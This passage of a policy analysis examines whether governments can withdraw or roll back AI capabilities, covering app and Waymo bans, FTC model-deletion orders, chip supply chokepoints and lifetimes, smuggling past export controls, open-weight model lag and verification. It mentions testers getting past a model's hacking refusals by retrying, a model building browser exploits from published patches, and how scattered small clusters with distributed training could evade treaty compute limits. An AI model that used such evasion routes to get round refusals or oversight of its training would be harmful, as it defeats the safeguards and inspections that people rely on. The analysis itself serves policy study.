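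Regulators may have more success with the companies that bring users to the apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, officials have asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Shultz and colleagues would extend this to payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. There are far fewer of these companies than possible nudification sites, which could help regulators somewhat as the small number of producers helped them restrict CFCs. If the companies cooperated, casual users would find the apps much harder to reach, but someone with an open-weight model on a home computer could still make the images.

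### Waymo on California's freeways

California's action against Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, was much narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the department said similar incidents had occurred in May and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

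Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The same cars, with the same software, kept carrying passengers on city streets, so one company had withdrawn one use of the technology. Passengers could take a slower route or a car with a human driver, and Waymo's freeway rides had been available to them only since the previous year. Anyone could also see whether a driverless car was on a freeway.

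Waymo disputed how serious the problem was, as Anthropic had, but California was in a stronger legal position than the federal government had been in June. Waymo already needed a state permit, so the department could simply change it. The department also set a general condition for lifting the ban, that Waymo show it has corrected the faults. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026. The rides had resumed after an earlier pause over safety problems. This kind of withdrawal is more like grounding an aircraft than ending the use of leaded petrol, since everyone involved expects the product to return.

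### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than suspending access and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it told Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures without proper consent. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to scrap a model entirely. LexBlog observed that such an order could put a company out of business, although Everalbum said it had already closed the previous summer.

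These orders punish a company for how it obtained its data, not for building a capability considered too dangerous to exist. The same company could train a similar model on lawfully collected data, and everyone else's facial recognition software stayed in use. The orders also do not solve the problem of proving that no copy of a model remains. A domestic regulator can tolerate that uncertainty better than a rival state can, because the regulator can punish a company that lies.

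The FTC may now be giving up the practice. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said in March 2026 that people see the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". The agency has also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* connects that decision to the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI. Restrictions on AI can therefore disappear after a change of government even when the restricted product has not changed.

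### Why general capability is harder to withdraw

The strongest reason to doubt that single withdrawals could grow into a general rollback is that other AI remained available in most of these cases. Customers could do without Fable 5 because they had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If a government withdrew all the leading models together, customers would lose the substitutes that made each one easy to give up. An order to one company was enough to remove Fable 5, but a general rollback would have to reach every developer in every country and everyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model.

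Supporters of chip control can fairly reply that none of these cases tested their proposal, because the US government acted against Fable 5 alone and never tried to limit the hardware that runs rival models. The cases show that governments can withdraw particular models and uses. But the claim that they cannot lower general capability rests on reasoning about who holds the capability and what could substitute for it, and chip control might change that reasoning.

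A government could also try to withdraw each dangerous model as it appeared. This could keep the most advanced capabilities away from the public for a while, if the developers had kept the weights private. But it would work only until a developer in another country caught up, and then the government would need that country to withdraw its model too.

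## Whether chip makers could play the part that CFC makers played

Governments got rid of CFCs mainly by controlling a few chemical companies, and supporters of chip control hope to do the same with the companies that make AI chips. Even fewer firms can make advanced chips than could make CFCs, so the comparison works well there. It works less well in other respects, because chips keep running for years after they leave the factory, chip makers have no substitute to sell, and China is building its own chip industry.

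### The chip supply chain

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Apart from Huawei, these designers rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Its factories use lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

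A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The finished chips go into data centres, most of which belong to a handful of American companies.

| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
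| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Five companies account for the vast majority of AI computing power |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One company |
| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC makes chips for Huawei in China | A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT and XMC are starting up in China | Three companies make nearly all of it, and Nvidia buys about half |
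| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Five companies own 71% of AI computing power |

The figure for data centres is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total.

Several of these stages are chokepoints, with so few producers that whoever controls the stage controls everything downstream. The CFC industry had more than a dozen producers around the world, and none held a position like ASML's. CFCs were also much easier to make, and factories in eastern China apparently produced them illegally for years after 2012. A secret factory for advanced chips is far less likely, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

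Controls at some stages of chip production would take effect faster than at others. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep using the ones they had, but the supply of new chips would run out within months if TSMC or the memory makers stopped work.

### How long existing chips would last

CFC users had to keep buying, because spray cans ran out and cooling systems leaked. A data centre that can't get new chips can go on using the ones it has, so if production ended, the world's stock would shrink only as fast as chips failed. If a fixed share *f* of the working chips fails each year, a share (1 − *f*)^*t* is left after *t* years. Half would be left after 13.5 years if 5% fail annually, and after 6.6 years if 10% do.

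Nobody has long records for modern AI chips, because large AI data centres are only a few years old. Some of the best data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs between 2012 and 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation there and finds that reliability depends on how well the chips shed heat. The table converts several measurements into yearly losses.

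| Evidence | Yearly loss | Years until half remain |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, best-cooled chips: over 90% still working after six years | Under 2% | About 40 or more |
| Titan, warmer chips in the same cabinets: over 60% after six years | Up to 8% | About 8 or more |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s over 54 days | About 9% | About 7 |
| Titan, all chips: 2.8 years on average before a failure | About 30% | About 2 |

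The Titan survival rates come from Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* and cover only the bottom level of the machine, where cooling was best. The 30% figure is an assumption in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and it includes Titan's early troubles. Hardware faults forced the operators to rework Titan three times, and the replacement chips they installed in 2017 lasted much longer.

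Tom's Hardware calculated the 9% from interruptions while Meta was training a model. That figure probably overstates permanent losses, because operators can often restart or repair a chip that has interrupted a job. But chips may fail more often as they age, so a loss of 5 to 10% a year seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure could be lower.

Repairs could make a large difference. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's report of failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters. The supplier had to repair many of these failures. If a production ban also covered spare parts, more of them would become permanent, although owners could use parts from broken machines to repair others.

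Some writers, including MIRI, say AI chips last only a few years. A widely repeated figure of three years at most comes from an unnamed Google engineer. Companies often replace chips early, but usually because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and that reason would disappear if nobody could buy newer ones. France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs heavily for five or six years and then more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2020.

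Better software can also make up for lost chips. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was when new. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year after production stopped, 59% would be left after five years. If software doubled their speed in that time, total computing capacity would be about 18% higher than when production stopped.

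Chip failures would disrupt large training runs first, because one faulty chip can stop a job that uses thousands. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on an academic supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. Running an existing model can take only a few working chips, so wear would hold back new models well before it made existing ones unusable.

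The stock is also growing much faster than it could wear out. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity as of November 2026 was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier. If capacity grew at that pace for another year before governments stopped production, losses of 10% a year would take about nine years to bring it back to its current level.

### What chip makers would lose

The CFC business that DuPont gave up was a poor one, and DuPont could accept limits partly because it expected to sell the substitutes at a much higher price. AI chips are Nvidia's main business, and it has no substitute to sell, because only another AI chip can do the same work. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which would be worth more than $200 billion at around $40,000 each, the price of a current leading model.

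Nvidia has adapted quickly to rules that change what it may sell. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, the company developed the H20, a weaker chip that met the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted those too. Chip makers might respond in a similar way if governments required new chips to report their location or let inspectors check their use. The compliant chip would then play the part of DuPont's new refrigerant, giving chip makers a reason to support regulating chips but not to support reducing their number.

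Export controls are a poor test of whether chip makers would accept a worldwide halt. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described a chip shortage in May and argued that every chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies and allies. During a shortage, complying with export controls may cost a chip maker little because it can sell to customers in other countries, whereas a worldwide halt would leave it with no other customers.

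The companies that own most of the chips might object less than chip makers to a halt in production. If production stopped but people could keep using existing hardware, the five largest owners would control most of a resource that nobody could expand, and they could charge more for it. Google and Amazon also design chips, but they make much of their money from using them or renting them out. The large owners could come to support a production halt, but they would have strong reason to oppose the next step, in which governments switched off their machines.

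### Chips made in China

Most of the companies that dominated CFC production were in countries that signed the Montreal Protocol early. Most of the chip supply chain is likewise in the United States and countries friendly to it. China is the exception, and its industry is small but growing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce computing power equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026, about 1/25 of Nvidia's 23 million. Testimony on the Hudson Institute website cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2% of American output.

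Memory is the main obstacle for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind that Chinese firms can supply. The rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States tightened its controls in December 2024 or got through smugglers. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

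Lithography will hold China back for longer. US export controls restrict sales of advanced machines to China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, therefore uses older machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

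Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what China can do with these chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips were available when each building opened. From this they estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China, but has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

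Most of the chips at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, are Ascend 910Cs. Engineers who took a 910C apart found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The data centre therefore probably contains many foreign parts, and China could not have built it as quickly without them.

Chinese developers have also found it hard to train models on Huawei's chips, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. Running finished models is easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz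 China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

China's small share of production would matter much more if everyone else stopped. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would bring the stock to at least 43 million. If 10% of that stock failed each year, the world would lose about 4.3 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei could replace a fifth of them at its present rate. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million a year by 2030, several times the number lost. Even Huawei's current output would be enough for several new clusters large enough for frontier training, so a halt without China would not even freeze AI capabilities at their current level.

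China would also have reason to think a halt unfair. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and if production stopped everywhere, China could not catch up. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. The Montreal Protocol drew countries in by restricting trade with those that stayed out, but the United States already restricts China's access to chips, and China has responded by trying to make its own. As it makes more of them, the threat of losing foreign chips will be less effective.

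### How well export controls have worked

The American controls on chip exports are the nearest thing to a trial of this approach, and smugglers have often got around them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The researchers added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then made a separate estimate from the number of black-market sellers and how much each sold. Much of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went unnoticed, since the researchers think the authorities and journalists could have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the total.

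Some of the alleged schemes were very large. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it could account for only about 86,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Senators from both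 parties questioned Huang sharply, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government let him (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). CFC producers came under similar pressure before they changed course, but these senators want to keep chips only from China.

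The government has also changed how strict its export controls are. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. The conditions limit sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers and give the US government 25% of the price, so it too has a financial interest in the sales.

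Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that strict controls shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. But this argument depends on AI progress having levelled off, which it has not. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

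Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this use at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will make that year, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is too new to judge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as part of a wider push that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' outputs.

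| How Chinese companies get computing power | H100-equivalents | Would a halt outside China stop new supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production, 2026 | 880,000 | Only in part |
| Smuggling, up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | Yes, once smugglers ran out of existing chips |
| Renting abroad, 2026 | About 1 million | Yes, though existing chips would stay for rent |
| Legal imports of H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Yes |

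The smuggling figures are weaker evidence against a halt in production than against export rules. Under export rules, Nvidia still makes millions of chips and sells them around the world, and officials have to keep some of them out of one country. If the factories stopped, smugglers could only move chips that already existed. The changes in American policy are a more serious problem. The United States loosened its controls within months of tightening them, and a rollback that relied on chips wearing out would have to last through several American elections.

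### What control of production could achieve

Controlling chip production does little to help withdraw a single model (level 1), because the chips that run it are already in place. The US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours with an order to one company, and no restriction on chip factories could have worked as fast.

Stopping chip production is also an imprecise way to remove one kind of capability (level 2), because the same chip can translate a letter or help design a weapon. Governments could instead require new chips to have built-in limits on what they run, if engineers can make such limits reliable. At the present rate of growth, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of computing capacity, so the limits would soon cover most of the world's computing power. Older chips would still work without the limits, and there would be plenty of them for anyone who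 needed only a few. Stopping production would also stop the new chips from spreading, so governments would have to decide how far to cut production and how far to rely on chips with limits.

If the goal were a general reduction in AI capability (level 3), a halt in chip production would at first only stop growth, and even that would take time. Epoch AI allows about five months from the start of manufacturing to a finished chip and about three more before the chip is running. If factories finished the chips they had started but began no new ones, capacity would nearly double before levelling off, assuming growth at its recent pace. It would then take roughly 7 to 14 years to halve, provided China stopped too and governments banned or limited more efficient software. For a faster reduction, governments would have to switch off chips that people already own, and they could not locate those chips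 through control of the factories.

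## How many hold the capability, and how fast that number grows

The world's AI chips would take many years to wear out, but an AI capability can spread from one company to thousands of people in a few months. It spreads mainly because some developers publish their models' weights, but also because better methods keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given ability. In future, developers may be able to train large models on many small groups of chips that inspectors would struggle to find.

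### Holders at each stage

Perhaps a dozen companies in the world could train a frontier model, even on a generous definition of the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Several companies that publish weights are close behind, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States.

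Publishing a model's weights creates many more holders. Cloud companies can run the model on their own servers and sell access. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that the licence for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model, has "no regional limits", so a cloud company in any country can offer it without asking permission. Anyone else who downloads the weights and has enough chips to run them is also a holder, and nobody keeps a count of these holders.

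The chips are a real obstacle for the largest models. The best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the "3T-class", and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that it has the same base as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights take 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 18 of them, and running it takes a few more. That is slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Eighteen H100s would cost about $700,000, but people can also rent chips, and newer ones have more memory.

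Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a capability that first appears in one company's data centre is available within a year to people with a good gaming computer.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

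Researchers have measured hacking more closely than any other dangerous capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models individual hacking tasks and lets them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a smaller lag between open-weight models and the frontier in July 2026 than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. A broader analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

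| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Ergo, Amazon's model and the best American open one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
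| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and answers to public questions can end up in the training data. The estimated lag also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced the model in October, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored it above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. On that index there was hardly any lag. However, the lag could be longer than released models show, because Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

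AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the most direct comparison with a model that a government tried to withdraw, Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed at this level even though, according to Maier, Moonshot had deliberately reduced its ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights.

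### The lag as a time limit

A government that wants to take a dangerous capability away from everyone can do so with orders to a few companies only until an open-weight model has the capability too. Most of the estimates put that point three to seven months after the first closed model with the capability comes out, and officials would spend part of that time finding out what the model can do and deciding whether to act.

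Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If the US government had made its June suspension permanent, people could still have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills less than five months after the order, assuming AISI's result holds outside simulated networks.

A government that acted early might get more time than these figures suggest. The lags were measured while the leading closed models were nearly always on sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models, which requires access to them. An early withdrawal might therefore slow the developers who are catching up, though nobody has tested this. Governments could also act before release if developers had to report dangerous capabilities as soon as they found them.

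Some commentators think the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones is too short to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep strong hacking AI from people who would misuse it. AISI sees the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. A few months is useful for that even if the withdrawal eventually fails.

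Defenders also have to get fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Bans on hosting and on new releases

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, because an order to delete them would have to reach everyone with a copy, and any of them could make another before complying. Safeguards inside the model give little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

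A ban on hosting would still cut most people off from the largest models. Few people own 18 H100s, so most depend on a company that does. But a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group could buy its own chips, and anyone with a home computer could run smaller models.

Americans could also get around a US ban on serving Chinese models by using hosts in other countries. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on chip regulation, Alexander doubts that such a ban would achieve much. But he expects that foreign companies would block American users if the US government demanded it, which would leave access mainly to people who know how to disguise their location.

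Alexander thinks a Chinese ban on producing new open-weight models would work, because it would apply to only a handful of companies. The best recent models cost more than $100 million to train, so hobbyists could not replace them. If China alone stopped publishing, Amazon's Ergo would be the best open model, and on Raschka's figures the lag would roughly double to six months. A longer delay would require the United States to join the ban. Open releases might also become rare without a ban, since companies may not want to give away a model that costs $10 billion to train.

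Developers already hold back some releases for safety. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about twelve days before it published the weights. During such periods only the developer holds the model, so its government has a last chance to test it and stop publication.

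A ban on new releases would not stop people from improving the models they already have. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that all the improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone with enough chips and skill could train a downloaded model further in the same way. MIRI's draft therefore limits this kind of training, but inspectors would have to find the training.

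### Demand after the June 2026 suspension

Many commentators expected the suspension of Claude Fable 5 to push users towards models that nobody could switch off. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes analysts who thought governments and companies would look for alternatives to American models. Z.ai encouraged the idea, saying advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

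The measurements from that time are little help in judging whether they were right. In Gordon's figures for the week of 8 June, Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. The government did not issue its order until that Friday evening, so the ranking shows that Chinese models were already popular there. Price is one likely reason, since a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

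Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. The company had also just released GLM-5.2, one day after the order according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so investors could have been reacting to either event or both. A company's share price also does not measure how much its models are used.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that users valued permanence. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly because it was fast and partly because nobody else could change the version they were using. Finding out whether the suspension itself increased demand would require comparing use before, during and after those 19 days, and accounting for the new release and the difference in price.

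### How quickly training gets cheaper

Developers can retrain a lost model, and each year they need less computing power to do so. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which includes better network designs, training methods and choices of data. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Estimates of the rate vary widely, perhaps partly because researchers count different things. The first company to develop a capability has to work out how to do it, but later ones can distil the leader's model and copy published methods, so the higher rates are more plausible for these followers. Followers also matter most for a rollback, because the aim is to keep people from regaining a capability that already exists.

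Even the lowest rate would quickly bring in more developers. Alexander says the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the computation needed to a third each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $23 million in a year and about $5 million in two. A halt in chip production would probably stop the fall in chip prices, but developers would still have the better methods.

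Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed limit on training. If a capability needs *G* times the permitted computation and that requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the capability comes within the limit after ln *G* / ln *r* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, using the two main limits from MIRI's draft, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require no permission below 10²² FLOP.

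| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP (100 times less) | Years until it fits under 10²² FLOP (10,000 times less) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (illustration of much slower progress) | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2 | 4 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the faster rates, governments would have to lower the limits almost every year and would soon be trying to control clusters small enough to fit in an office. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well.

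No one knows how much a research ban would slow progress, because the estimates of 3 to 60 come from years when thousands of people worked on the problem with rapidly growing numbers of chips. Researchers often test an idea on a small model, then check whether it still helps on a large one. A ban on large experiments would prevent that check, leaving some promising methods unproven. Few people can advance the frontier, so it would be harder for a government to hire many of them for a secret project unnoticed.

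Some progress would continue anyway, because people could run small experiments on unmonitored chips and distil the strong models that a freeze would leave in use. A rollback that removed the closed models would make distillation harder, but people could still copy the open ones. The biggest uncertainty is AI that does AI research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do their work.

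### Training one model in many places

Limits on data centres are based on the assumption that training a frontier model requires a large cluster in one place. In ordinary training, chips work on different parts of the same batch of data and combine their results before starting the next batch. These constant exchanges require very fast connections. Distributed training spreads the work over distant sites that exchange results less often or send less data.

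Large companies already split training runs between big data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Sites of that size are easy to find, so training on many small, scattered clusters would be more useful to someone avoiding inspectors, but it is much less advanced. Alexander puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips.

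The most important recent result is Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Its method divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model on different data. A central program collects the changes one fragment of the model at a time, combines them and sends the result back. It doesn't wait for every group, so if one breaks down, the others keep training, and the broken group catches up when it returns.

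In experiments, this method of training across separate groups of chips took about a hundred times less data traffic between groups than ordinary training. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training. Groups with different types of chip could work together, even though some were much slower than others. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

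These models were small. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. The researchers simulated the failures of more than a million chips but trained on only thousands. However, the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, which makes it more likely to work at frontier scale.

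If it does, a group could in principle avoid MIRI's limits by using clusters that are each too small to be covered. Sixteen H100s running at half speed perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. Two hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if splitting the work between them caused no loss of efficiency. The 3,200 chips would cost around $130 million, which many governments and large companies could afford.

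Memory would be an obstacle, however. In Google's method, every group holds a complete copy of the model, and training takes several times as much memory as storing the weights, so sixteen H100s could not train a model of Kimi K3's size this way. Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their size limit, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. But a lower size limit means more intrusive inspections, and a skilled operator might be able to disguise the traffic.

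A government with a hidden stock of AI chips is a more realistic danger than someone training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers. Alexander cites an estimate from Plan A that training one such model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. But a government could divide its chips among many ordinary-looking buildings, where inspectors searching for a single large data centre would be less likely to find them.

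## What inspectors could and could not verify

Rival countries are unlikely to give up AI, or even to stop improving it, unless each can check that the others have done the same. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training models or running them, which models they run, and whether a model that someone agreed to delete is gone. They could find most large data centres today. Researchers have designed and begun testing ways to check what the chips are doing, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy of a model remains.

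| Question | What exists | Prototypes and designs | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Satellite images and sales records, which reveal most large sites | Chips that report their location; searches of electricity data for small clusters | Finding small or well-hidden sites in a country that does not cooperate |
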